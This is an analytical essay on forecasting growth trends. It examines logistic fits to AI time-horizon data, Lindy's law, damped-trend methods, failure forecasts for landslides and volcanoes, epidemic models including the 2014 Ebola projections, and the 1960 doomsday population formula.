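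### A turning point for AI on 6 June 2025

In its original study of time horizons, METR fitted an S-curve, found a turning point far in the future, and took this as evidence against an early plateau. Ge, Bastani and Bastani repeated the exercise with more recent data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a University of Pennsylvania preprint dated 9 February 2026. They used the 15 models that were the best available at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their fitted logistic curve had its turning point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint.

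They also proposed an explanation for why growth might look exponential and then stop. In their second model, an AI system's time horizon is the product of two parts:

time horizon = A × base ability × (1 + B × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes from larger models and more training data, and reasoning ability is included only for reasoning models. Each part follows its own logistic curve over time, and A and B set the scale. The fitted turning points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability began to level off soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning then kept overall growth going.

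Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced turning points at first grows exponentially at the sum of their rates. Each time a component passes its turning point, it largely stops contributing to growth, so growth slows until the last component levels off. Further exponential growth then requires a new component, such as another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. They say that we can judge whether to expect one only from knowledge of the field.

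The turning points themselves have little support. The reasoning curve rests on about seven models released within 14 months, and its turning point was almost seven months after the last of them. The comparison of errors is also weak. Ge and colleagues judged every curve by its mean squared error in raw time horizons, although they and METR had fitted the curves in three different ways:

| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error |
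|---|---|---|
| One logistic curve | raw time horizons | 27 |
| Two parts, logistic | success on individual tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | logarithms of time horizons | 340 |
| Two parts, flexible curves | success on individual tasks | 512 |
| Two parts, exponential | success on individual tasks | 2,875 |

The single logistic curve has the smallest error, but it is the only one fitted to minimise that error. The same problem reversed the result of the LessWrong dispute. The table lacks the most useful comparison, an exponential fitted to raw values. The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. A two-part exponential model can match a plain exponential arbitrarily closely if its reasoning part is small enough, yet its error is more than eight times that of METR's exponential.

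Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that the errors are "not directly comparable", that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them, and that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's. They say they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they call continued exponential growth plausible.

New models soon contradicted the fitted curve. Alexander lists the paper first among misidentified S-curves and describes a chart where the next AI model released after the analysis lies above the curve. METR's own estimates also contradict the curve. Its turning point fell between the releases of OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which had time horizons of about 1.5 and 1.8 hours, so its ceiling was only a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the latest model in the data and had an estimated time horizon of almost five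 hours. That estimate alone was weak evidence, because its wide error range included values low enough to fit the curve. But by November 2026 the longest estimate for a public model was about 27 hours, and the change in METR's tasks can hardly explain so large a difference.

This failure refutes the single logistic curve as a forecast, but Ge and colleagues had said that they weren't trying to make one. Their criticism of METR also holds up. If a logistic fit can't locate a turning point from early data, METR's distant turning point was no evidence against an early plateau. But such a fit can't locate a turning point in the recent past either, so the paper's conclusion that the growth of AI ability is "plateauing or possibly linear" goes well beyond showing that the data leave the question open.

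### Does every exponential become an S-curve?

No physical quantity can grow exponentially forever, which is a good reason to reject a forecast that runs past a known limit. But we can't infer from this when growth will slow. Growth can also collapse or, as in the Spanish model, continue at a slower exponential rate, so the common reply to exponential forecasts, that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, is not always true. Sometimes a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limit. Alexander gives the example of airspeed records, which rose through several generations of engines before stalling at about 3,500 kilometres an hour.

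A forecast with a badly placed turning point can be worse than one with no turning point. Suppose a quantity has reached 10 on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, and two forecasters know its current growth rate exactly. One assumes it will keep growing exponentially at that rate. The other assumes that the turning point is now, which implies a ceiling of 20. The unit of time is the quantity's doubling time early in its growth.

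| | After 3 doubling times | After 6 doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 47 | 88 |
| Exponential forecast | 65 | 422 |
| Logistic forecast with the turning point now | 19.5 | 20 |

At first, the exponential, which ignores the ceiling, has a smaller error than a logistic curve that puts the ceiling too low. Later, the exponential is too high by a factor of 4.8 and the logistic curve is too low by a factor of 4.4. Neither curve is the cautious choice in general, and which error matters more depends on the decision. A hospital may be more concerned about expecting too few patients, and an investor about expecting too many customers.

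Modellers who insist on stating a ceiling still have a good case. An exponential forecast with no ceiling implicitly assumes that growth will end after the forecast period. If the modeller doesn't say so, readers can't check this, and they may extend the curve much further than the modeller intended. Estimating a ceiling also makes the modeller work out what the growth depends on and how much of that is left. Even a rough estimate helps, because when exponential growth ends depends so little on the exact ceiling.

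This is a reason to estimate the ceiling from outside evidence and give it as a range, rather than read it off the early part of the curve. An early forecast can work very well when outside evidence supplies the ceiling. In late 2021, the Omicron variant of COVID-19 was replacing Delta, and its share of cases could not go above 100%. The mathematics magazine Plus describes a projection that extended a straight line in log-odds when Omicron made up less than 2% of cases. The projected timing agreed with later survey data. The forecasters had to estimate only Omicron's current share and how fast it was gaining on Delta, and early data are informative about both.

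The 100% limit worked for Omicron because the variant took over almost completely. In the obesity forecasts, the same limit was too high to be much use. Forecasts of AI ability have no comparable limit, since a time horizon has no obvious maximum. Alexander therefore asks anyone who expects AI progress to stop soon to explain what will stop it, with estimates for things like data centres and better algorithms, or else to use a rule based on how long the trend has already lasted.

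## How long will a trend last if its cause is unknown?

For trends that nobody understands, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot coined the name in 1982, after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen that appears in a 1964 article about how long comedians' careers last.

### A random moment in a trend's life

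The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived a precise version in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). He assumed that we observe a thing at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted t so far and will last T in total, the fraction t/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The thing ends within a further time x if T is less than t + x, which means that t/T is greater than t/(t + x). The chance of that is

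1 − t/(t + x) = x/(t + x)

The chance is one half when x equals t, so the median time left equals the age. The 95% range for the time left runs from 1/39 of the age to 39 times the age. Gott first had the idea in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

Alexander applied the rule to AI in the Astral Codex Ten post of May 2026. He dated the era of scaling, in which developers have built ever larger AI models, from 2019, so it was seven years old. Under the rule, the chance that the trend would end within two years was 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

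Alexander describes the rule as a forecast that the trend will last another seven years "on average", but 22% is correct only if seven years is the median. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the median and the mean time left can't both always equal the age. In Gott's version the mean is infinite. Ord also discusses a mechanism in which a thing's health drifts up and down at random and the thing ends when its health hits a floor, which makes the median time left three times the age. For a seven-year-old trend, the three versions give:

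| Version | Chance of ending within two years | Median time left |
|---|---|---|
| Random drift | 12% | 21 years |
| Median time left equals age (Gott) | 22% | 7 years |
| Mean time left equals age | 40% | 2.9 years |

### A bet on six old dogs

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott's derivation proves much less than it seems to. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he agrees that the formula holds for something we find in progress without knowing its age. But once we know the age, we should compare the thing only with others that reached the same age, and how long those last depends on what kind of thing they are. A 30-minute kitchen timer that has been ticking for 20 minutes will ring in 10 minutes, but Gott's formula gives it an even chance of ticking for at least 20 more.

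In 1999, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of these six, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour, that the dog wouldn't live to twice its age. Gott's formula gave each dog an even chance of living that long, so he could expect to gain $3,000 in total. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died. If the formula had been right and the dogs' chances independent, Caves would have had a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six bets.

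Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replies that the rule applies to a dog picked at random from the list, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. He expected his 95% range to be right for at least 22 of the 24 dogs. He also reports a larger test on the 313 world leaders in power when his 1993 paper came out. By 2003, 312 of these cases had been decided, and the range was right in 295 of them, or 94.6%.

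Both men have a point, because a rule can be right on average over a population and still be poor for most of its members. Ord shows that if we always assume a thing's remaining life equals its age, the estimate is too low in the first half of its life and too high in the second. The errors therefore balance for anything that ends, including people and dogs. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* tests the rule on the wheeled huts sea bathers once changed in, which were in use for about 185 years. Doubling their age gave a total lifespan within 25% of the true one only from 1805 to 1851, about a quarter of the time. The same fraction applies to any lifespan, because doubling the age comes that close only between 37.5% and 62.5% of the way through.

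Gott's range is also so wide that its predictions easily succeed. Caves's earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), examined the long lifetimes that the formula allows. At the end of November 1999, the formula gave the musical *Cats*, which closed 285 days later, a one-in-ten chance of running for at least another 154 years.

Caves accepts Gott's formula for things with no identifiable time scale, and Ord gives a derivation that is better suited to such cases. Suppose a trend has a constant chance of ending each year, but we don't know what the chance is and treat every rate k from 0 to some maximum K as equally likely. The chance of lasting for a time t is then the average of e^(−kt) over all those rates:

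(1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

For large t this is close to 1/(Kt), so a trend that has reached age t lasts at least a further x with probability t/(t + x), as in Gott's formula. Its survival is evidence that the yearly risk was low all along, not that the trend has become sturdier. The result depends on allowing risks arbitrarily close to zero, and it fails if the risk grows exponentially.

### How firm is the 22%?

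The answer depends heavily on the start date. Counting from 2017, which Alexander also mentions, makes the trend nine years old and lowers the chance to 18%. Counting from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, raises the chance to 55%.

2024 is a plausible starting point because Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape. Epoch AI's best forecasts for the measures that sped up used a separate line for reasoning models, which suggests that the shape changed when those models arrived. The 22% covers any change of shape, including an acceleration as well as a slowdown.

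It also matters whether we measure a trend's life in years or in growth, and Gott's formula gives no basis for choosing between them. Suppose a quantity doubles every year, and each extra unit, such as a dollar of investment, has the same unknown chance of meeting an obstacle that ends the growth. The formula then applies to units instead of years. The trend has a 50% chance of ending within a year, by which time the quantity would have doubled, and a 75% chance of ending within two years, by which time it would have quadrupled. Ord points out that one could forecast an album's future sales from its past sales in the same way.

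Some trends come to our attention at a special moment. Gott wouldn't use his rule at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. Most people hear of a fad near its peak. But if attention depends only on a trend's age and size so far, it doesn't affect the forecast once we know the trend's age, because among trends of the same age and size, those about to end get no more attention than those that will last. Selection does matter if we test the rule on famous trends, because many of them became famous by lasting.

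Some readers of Alexander's post objected, correctly, that nobody has shown that periods of exponential growth have the distribution of lifetimes that the rule assumes. Testing this would require a list of trends compiled when they began, including those that soon ended.

Known causes should override the rule. When Gott's paper appeared, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, and Gott compares three 95% ranges for his remaining time in office:

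| Information used | Range |
|---|---|
| Time in office so far | 3 to 4,953 days |
| Terms of earlier presidents | 72 to 4,295 days |
| Term limits, chance of re-election and risk of early departure | 226 to 2,796 days |

Clinton left after 2,795 days. All three ranges were right, but the last was the most useful by far, because a two-term limit makes a 13-year stay very unlikely.

For AI, we know some of the time scales too, such as how long data centres take to build. Alexander accepts this and offers Lindy's law only as a default for people who distrust more detailed models. He writes that forecasters who study the causes expect scaling to continue at the current rate for another few years. Lindy's law counts against being confident that a trend will end soon or that it will last much longer. It gives a seven-year-old trend a 78% chance of lasting two more years, but only a 33% chance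 of lasting 14 more. AI systems have kept improving since May 2026, but this barely tests the formula, which gave the trend only about a 7% chance of ending by early December.

### Damping a trend

Businesses often have to forecast thousands of sales figures without studying the cause of each trend. In the 1980s, Gardner, then an analyst for the US Navy, was worried about forecasts of demand for repair parts that were too high and led to excess stocks. With Ed McKenzie he developed a method that flattens a trend gradually. As Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, define it, the forecast for m steps ahead is

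L + (φ + φ² + … + φ^m) × b

L is the current level and b is the current slope. Both are running averages that give the most weight to recent data. The damping factor φ usually lies between 0 and 1 and comes from fitting the method to past data. With φ = 1, the forecast is a straight line. With φ below 1, each step adds φ times as much as the step before, and the forecast approaches a limit of L + b × φ/(1 − φ). Here are forecasts for a level of 100 and a slope of 10:

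| Steps ahead | φ = 1 | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 109 | 108 |
| 5 | 150 | 137 | 127 |
| 10 | 200 | 159 | 136 |
| 18 | 280 | 176 | 139 |
| Limit | none | 190 | 140 |

In a later paper, *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, Gardner and McKenzie interpret φ as a measure of how persistent the trend is. For example, φ = 0.9 gives the same average forecast as a trend with a 10% chance of stopping for good at each step. Under Lindy's law, the average trend also fades, but more and more slowly as the trend ages. After 14 more years, a seven-year-old trend would still add a third of its original yearly gain on average, compared with 23% for φ = 0.9.

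### The Makridakis competitions

Since 1982, the statistician Spyros Makridakis has run competitions that compare forecasting methods on data the forecasters haven't seen. The first used 1,001 series, mostly of business and economic figures, and tested forecasts up to 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months ahead. Straight-line methods typically overshot at long horizons. Gardner and McKenzie ran their method on the same series, and the table shows the average percentage errors:

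| Steps ahead | Damped | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% |
| All horizons | 16.2% | 18.1% |

The errors at 12 and 18 steps come from monthly series alone, which is why they aren't much larger than the errors at 6. Damping helped the typical series less, reducing the median error over all horizons from 8.8% to 8.4%, which means much of the gain came from avoiding very bad forecasts. Better starting values mattered even more than damping. With that change alone, Gardner and McKenzie cut the straight-line method's average error from 22.9% in the original competition to 18.1%.

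The fourth competition, M4, was held in 2018 and used 100,000 series (MOFC's *M4 competition*). On its slightly different measure of percentage error, the damped trend had an error of 12.7% and the straight line 13.8%. A method that ignored trends had an error of 13.1%, so extending the latest slope in full was less accurate than assuming no trend. On the yearly series, with forecasts up to six years ahead, the error was 15.2% for the damped trend and 16.4% for the straight line.

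But damping every trend is risky. One commercial system in the first competition did this and generally had the lowest median errors, but its average error was poor because it badly underestimated a few strong trends. Gardner and McKenzie's method bases the damping on each series' data. In a sample of 111 series, it damped the trend in more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series but only about 20% of the yearly ones, most of which had strong trends.

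### Which past trends to compare with

These results seem to conflict with the history of solar modules and transistors, whose costs fell for decades at fairly steady rates. A damping factor of 0.9 a year would have made forecasts of solar costs far too high. At the rate of decline that Lafond and colleagues measured, an undamped forecast has the cost falling to 9% of its starting level in 20 years, while the damped forecast has it falling only to 38%.

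This is partly because a slope estimated from recent monthly sales is often mostly noise, or reflects something temporary such as a promotion. Damping corrects for this by pulling the forecast towards no change, much as empirical Bayes pulls one house's crash rate towards the average. A slope averaged over 20 years contains less noise and needs less correction, and longer records did improve Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs. Selection explains some of the rest, because those hindcasts left out technologies that hadn't improved, while the competitions included many series with no lasting trend.

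For next year's sales of an ordinary product, the competition series are therefore the right comparison, and a damped trend is a good default. For the cost of a mass-produced technology with decades of steady data, other technologies are a better guide, and they support an undamped trend with a wide error range. Gott's formula is for cases where we know little more than a trend's age.

AI progress doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. Its record is much shorter than the one for solar modules, but its trend is far stronger than in most sales data. The best comparison would be with the early years of other fast-improving technologies, including ones that stalled, but failed technologies rarely leave long records. Damped and straight-line methods had almost the same errors one or two steps ahead, but the choice between them matters a great deal for a forecast ten years ahead. A few years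 of AI data aren't enough to determine how much to damp the trend.

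## When does a known mechanism make a growth curve reliable?

Gott's formula and damped trends suit forecasters who don't know why something is growing, but knowing the cause can sometimes justify much bolder extrapolation. Landslide researchers, for instance, use essentially the same method as the crash forecast, extending a line to the date when a moving slope's speed would become infinite.

Before a slope collapses, it usually creeps downhill faster and faster. In 1985, Fukuzono suggested plotting the inverse of its speed, in days per centimetre instead of centimetres per day. The line is horizontal if the slope creeps steadily, but falls if the slope accelerates, reaching zero at the forecast time of collapse. Intrieri, Carlà and Gigli (2019), in *Forecasting the time of failure of landslides at slope-scale*, call this by far the most used method. Voight (1988), in *A method for prediction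 of volcanic eruptions*, extended the idea to volcanoes, where the rate can be the speed of ground movement or the number of earthquakes a day.

### Why the line is straight

In Voight's equation, acceleration is proportional to some power of the speed v:

dv/dt = A·v^α

This is the growth rule dx/dt = k·x^p again, with speed as the growing quantity, so any α above 1 gives hyperbolic growth. With α = 2, the inverse speed changes at a rate of

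d(1/v)/dt = −(1/v²) × dv/dt = −(1/v²) × A·v² = −A

It falls by the same amount every day, which makes the plot a straight line, and two readings are enough to extend it. If the inverse speed is u₁ at time t₁ and u₂ at time t₂, the line reaches zero at

T = (t₂·u₁ − t₁·u₂) / (u₁ − u₂)

A gap between crashes is also an inverse rate, in days per crash, so Korzekwa's straight line was an inverse-rate plot with two readings.

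If α isn't 2, the plot is curved. The time left predicted by a straight line along its latest part is then α − 1 times the true time left, so with α = 1.5 and 20 days to go, the line gives 10 days. Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, cite observed values of α between 1 and 2. For landslides, α is usually close to 2, according to Intrieri and colleagues, so most people use the straight line and keep updating it.

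### How often the forecasts come true

Fukuzono got correct predictions for artificial slopes of sand and loam, which he sprinkled with water until they collapsed. Real slopes are harder to predict. On 5 September 2019, about 54,000 cubic metres of rock fell from Veslemannen, an unstable slope in Norway. Two lines fitted afterwards to the slope's acceleration come close enough that either would have been a very useful forecast. The line fitted to the slow acceleration of the previous two weeks gives a collapse time 12 to 42 hours too late, and the one fitted to a faster acceleration during rain that day gives a time about five hours too early.

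But Veslemannen had sped up after rain many times before and slowed down again each time. The authorities had used inverse speeds during the first evacuation, in 2014, but then found them of little practical value and set warnings by speed alone. They evacuated residents 16 times in all, and only the last evacuation preceded the collapse.

The standard way of fitting the line also tends to predict failure too early. Bell and colleagues simulated 200 noisy records of material that fails on day 1,000. In the last third of the period, the standard fit predicted failure too early in every record. This happens because taking inverses distorts the noise. Suppose the true rate is 2 earthquakes a day and two readings give 1 and 3. Their inverses, 1 and 0.33, average 0.67 instead of the correct 0.5. With a true rate of 20 and readings of 19 and 21, the average of the inverses is almost exactly right.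 The distortion therefore raises the early part of the line most, which makes the line too steep, so it reaches zero too soon.

Fitting the curve to the rates themselves removed nearly all of this bias in the simulations. For the earthquakes before Etna's eruption of September 1989, it also gave dates closer to the actual eruption, though still too early. The standard method routinely forecast a date that had already passed.

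Forecasts can be very uncertain even when the model is correct. *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes* (2013) simulates 500-day sequences of earthquakes that follow the assumed law exactly. With 25 days to go, 10% of the forecasts miss by more than 8 days if the exponent is known in advance, and by more than 18 days if it must be estimated from the same data. The study concludes that large errors and false alarms are inherent in the mathematics. Real sequences also deviate from the law, which makes the errors larger.

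*Performance of the 'Material Failure Forecast Method' in real-time situations* reports the largest test, which covers 64 sequences of earthquakes before eruptions in Mexico, Indonesia and Réunion. The method successfully forecast half of the eruptions when it had the complete records, and 36% when it had only the data available at each moment. Among the cases that met two criteria for a reliable forecast, 83% were successful, so the criteria help a lot in deciding when to trust the method. But all 64 sequences ended in an eruption, so these percentages don't show how often similar unrest ends without one.

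*Using volcanic tremor for eruption forecasting at White Island volcano, New Zealand* (2015) does report false alarms. Its automatic system would have given warning of four of five small eruptions between August 2011 and January 2014, a few hours ahead. The chance of an eruption was 21% on a day with a warning, 37 times the 0.57% chance on an average day, but about four in five warning days passed without an eruption. The researchers had tuned the system on data from the same period, so it would probably do worse on new data.

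This record is mediocre, but the crash forecast has neither a track record nor a mechanism behind it. Rock failure accelerates because each new crack shifts load onto the rock that is still intact. Monitoring also gives many readings, while the crash forecast relies on two gaps, and laboratory experiments and past failures show roughly what α to expect.

Volcanologists also have some idea of how steep the line should be. In one physical model of volcanoes where the crust is stretching, the gap between earthquakes tends to shrink by 0.001 to 0.01 days per day, so each earthquake raises the rate by about 0.1% to 1%. In the crash forecast, the gap shrinks by 4.7 days per day and each crash multiplies the rate by 5.7, both far above those ranges.

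The mechanism also has to connect the singularity to the event we care about. *First application of the failure forecast method to the GPS horizontal displacement* (2020) fits Voight's equation to nine years of ground movement at Campi Flegrei, a volcanic field in Italy. The fit gives a failure time, but the paper calls it speculative to interpret that time as the start of an eruption.

### A forecast that worked once

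Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano about 500 km off Oregon, swells as magma collects beneath it. In *Blog to chronicle eruption forecasts at Axial Seamount*, Chadwick and Nooner (2025) describe a forecasting method that assumes the volcano will erupt when it has swollen to about the same level as last time, or somewhat higher. They divide the remaining distance by the current rate of swelling, so the calculation has no singularity. In 2014, they used this method to forecast the next eruption within a one-year window, and the volcano erupted about seven months later, in April 2015.

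The threshold hasn't given a correct forecast since. In July 2024, when the centre of the volcano was rising by about 25 cm a year, Chadwick and Nooner forecast an eruption by the end of 2025. The rate then fell to about 16 cm a year and no eruption came. The idea of a threshold may still be correct, since the volcano was only about 10 cm above its 2015 level in October 2025 and the threshold had previously risen by 30 cm between eruptions. But the forecast also assumed that the volcano would keep swelling at a steady rate, which the mechanism doesn't guarantee. Chadwick and Nooner now expect an eruption before the end of 2026, based on the number of earthquakes per centimetre of uplift. They admit that if they keep moving the date, they will eventually be right without proving much.

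In *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment*, Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2025) set up a stricter test at the same volcano. Their model adds oscillations to a hyperbolic acceleration and has seven adjustable numbers. It matched 109 past landslides, eruptions and similar events, but only in hindsight. So since November 2025 they have sealed a new forecast roughly every month, publishing only a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to the file. By November 2026 they had sealed 12 forecasts, which they will open after the next eruption.

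This prevents them from quietly dropping or rewriting a bad forecast. However, they plan to work out the statistical criteria for success only after publishing the forecasts. With 12 or more dates to look at, the choice of criteria could matter quite a lot.

### How an epidemic runs out of people

Epidemics offer a mechanism that also includes a limit. The simplest model divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R):

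dS/dt = −β·S·I/N

dI/dt = β·S·I/N − γ·I

dR/dt = γ·I

When everyone else is susceptible, an infected person infects β others a day, and the infection lasts 1/γ days on average. An early case therefore infects R₀ = β/γ others, which epidemiologists call the basic reproduction number. The middle equation gives the growth rate of the number of infected people:

γ × (R₀·S/N − 1)

At first, S/N is close to 1 and the number of people currently infected grows exponentially. As people catch the disease, S falls and growth slows, until the number currently infected peaks at S/N = 1/R₀. With R₀ = 2, this happens when half the population is still susceptible. Those already infected continue to infect others, so the total number of people ever infected keeps rising after the peak.

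To find the final total, divide the first equation by the third. This gives dS/dR = −R₀·S/N, and therefore S = N·e^(−R₀·R/N) if almost everyone was susceptible at the start. At the end nobody is infected, so the share z of people who have had the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R₀·z)

For R₀ = 2, the solution is z = 0.797, so about 80% of people catch the disease.

A forecaster who sees only early case counts can't calculate this ceiling, for much the same reason that a logistic fit can't locate an epidemic's peak. The early growth rate is γ × (R₀ − 1), and many combinations of γ and R₀ give the same result. All three epidemics in the table grow by 5% a day at first:

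| Average length of infection | R₀ | Susceptible at the peak | Final share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1.25 | 80% | 37% |
| 10 days | 1.5 | 67% | 58% |
| 20 days | 2 | 50% | 80% |

Doctors can measure how long an infection lasts by following patients, without waiting for the curve to bend. That measurement and the early growth rate together determine which row applies, provided that the model correctly describes how people mix and what else might stop the disease.

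### 1.4 million cases of Ebola

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa did not meet that condition. *Understanding Ebola* collects estimates of R₀ for Liberia in 2014 that range from 1.36 to 1.83. Even the lowest implies that 48% of the population would eventually catch the disease. The outbreak ended with roughly 28,600 recorded cases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, which together have more than 20 million people. Even if the true number was several times higher, well under 1% were infected. A shortage of susceptible people therefore had almost nothing to do with the end of the epidemic. Isolating patients, burying the dead safely and avoiding contact made far more difference.

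In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published projections from a model called EbolaResponse. The model projected that, without further interventions or changes in people's behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015. Correcting for unreported cases raised this to 1.4 million. In a second scenario, where about 70% of patients were effectively isolated, the epidemic would decline.

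By 25 January, the three countries had reported 22,092 cases, according to the CDC's *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic — West Africa, January 2015* (2015). The projection of 550,000 was about 25 times that number. This is a fairer comparison than 1.4 million against the final 28,600, which gives a factor of about 49, because the 1.4 million includes unreported cases and the 28,600 does not.

That is a huge error for a forecast, but the CDC had published a scenario of what would happen if nothing changed, without estimating how likely that was. It was very unlikely, because governments and frightened families were bound to respond to an epidemic that kept doubling. The scenario was meant to show governments deciding whether to send help how much harm inaction might do. A hospital planner couldn't use it to get an expected number of patients.

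A conditional scenario's weakness is that it's hard to prove wrong. Once the conditions change, the final count can't confirm or refute it, so the only fair test is the period before the change. In Liberia that period was very short. The CDC's *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic — West Africa, November 2014* (2014) reports that weekly cases there peaked between 14 and 20 September, just before the scenario came out on 23 September. Its publication may have helped bring in aid, but it can't have caused that peak.

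### Growth slower than exponential

The scenario may also have been too high even for the conditions it described. The simple epidemic model assumes that everyone mixes with everyone else, but Ebola spreads through close contact, mostly among relatives and carers. An infected family soon runs out of uninfected members, even if the rest of the country is susceptible.

The epidemiologist Gerardo Chowell and his colleagues use a formula that allows for this, which *Is it growing exponentially fast?* sets out. If C is the total number of cases so far,

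dC/dt = r·C^p

with p between 0 and 1. This is once more the formula for linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth, but in the range between the first two. Its solution is

C = [r·(1 − p)·t + C₀^(1−p)]^(1/(1−p))

where C₀ is the starting number. With p = 0.5, cases grow with the square of time. The table shows three epidemics that all start with 100 cases and five new ones a day.

| | Day 14 | Day 60 | Day 120 |
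|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (exponential) | 201 | 2,009 | 40,343 |
| p = 0.8 | 193 | 1,049 | 5,154 |
| p = 0.5 | 182 | 625 | 1,600 |

Ordinary reporting errors would hide the differences between the curves after two weeks, but after four months the exponential is 25 times as high as the curve with p = 0.5.

Slower-than-exponential growth seems to be common in epidemics. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* lists earlier findings of it in influenza, smallpox, plague, measles, HIV and Ebola. National figures can hide this pattern. *Mathematical epidemiology* explains that the apparently exponential spread of Ebola in West Africa can be seen as many local outbreaks that started at different times, each growing more slowly than an exponential. The national total kept rising quickly because the disease kept reaching new places. A forecaster needs to know how many places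 are left and how fast the disease travels between them, which the national curve doesn't show.

The formula can forecast only the early rise. New cases per day are r·C^p, and C never falls, so the formula can't produce a peak. Multiplying the growth rate by 1 − C/K, as in a logistic curve, adds a peak. But *Transmission dynamics and control of COVID-19 in Chile, March-October, 2020* warns that the final size is then sensitive to small changes in p, and that the model can put the peak too early and underestimate how long an outbreak lasts. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, 2014), published two months after Liberia's epidemic peaked, found that different models led to different conclusions about whether it was slowing down.

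The value of p is also estimated from the case counts, so it describes the slowdown without identifying its cause. Clustered contacts, more cautious behaviour and delays in reporting could each produce p = 0.8, but they would affect the following month quite differently.

### Named and measured mechanisms

A mechanism makes a growth forecast more credible only once someone has measured its strength, because it's easy to name a mechanism for almost any curve. For example, we could say that wrecks outside Korzekwa's house distract passing drivers, who crash and distract others. We would then need to measure how many further crashes each wreck causes, a number that plays the same role as R₀. If it is 0.05, a wreck starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − 0.05), or about 1.05, crashes, including the first, before dying out. Police records of crashes on similar streets could supply the number without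 using Korzekwa's three dates.

Many serious models fall between naming a mechanism and measuring it. *Towards Landslide Predictions* uses a friction law from laboratory experiments. A slope can keep accelerating until it collapses if friction weakens as it speeds up, but it settles if friction strengthens. Applied after the fact, the model gave good predictions of the collapse at Vaiont in Italy up to 20 days ahead. It classed La Clapière in France as stable, and that slope did slow down after accelerating for several years in the 1980s. Extrapolating its inverse speed in a straight line during the acceleration would have predicted a collapse.

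That is an advantage over a fitted curve, but only the form of the law came from the laboratory. The researchers estimated its parameters from the movements of the two slopes, so a noisy record could still make the forecast wrong, and two cases studied in hindsight are a weak test. The model in *Forecasting Volcanic Eruptions* (2018) goes further by using independent constraints on how fast the load on the crust builds up, which leaves less to estimate from the trend. In the simulated eruptions, knowing just the exponent in advance cut the typical bad miss from 18 days to 8.

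But independent measurements can be poor. For Sierra Leone, *Understanding Ebola* lists R₀ values of 1.4, 2.02 and 2.53, which imply that anywhere from 51% to 90% of the population would eventually be infected. The lowest comes from a model with clustered contacts, and the review says it may be the most accurate. *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* estimates that each case in Liberia was still infecting more than 2.3 others until mid-October. That is hard to reconcile with weekly case counts, which had been below their peak since September.

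A good measurement can also go out of date. According to United Nations figures in *Understanding Ebola*, each case infected about 1.4 others in September 2014 and fewer than one by December. Both figures could be correct, but a forecaster who kept the September value in the epidemic model would have predicted that half the population would be infected.

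## Why did the forecast of infinite population in November 2026 fail?

The Ebola estimates went out of date within months. The best-known forecast of a singularity also relied on a feedback that later weakened, but it took more than 30 years to go visibly wrong. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. Their formula for the number of people in year t was

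N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The population becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, and the paper's full title gives the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. Each doubling takes about half the time left, so starting from 1960, the population doubles in 34 years, then 17, then 8.

The formula typically differed from the estimates by only about 7%, over a period in which the population grew roughly thirtyfold. Von Foerster and his colleagues also argued that they were barely extrapolating, because doomsday was only 4% further along the calendar than their last observation. But under the formula, the population doubles fewer than five times in the first 1,960 years and infinitely many times in the 67 years before doomsday.

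### A good forecast until the 1990s

The table compares the formula with modern estimates, mostly from the United Nations.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) | Formula too high or low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 | −8% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.3 | −6% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.2 | +12% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | a factor of 3.4 |
| 2026 (January) | 205 | 8.3 | a factor of 25 |

The real population was still slightly ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

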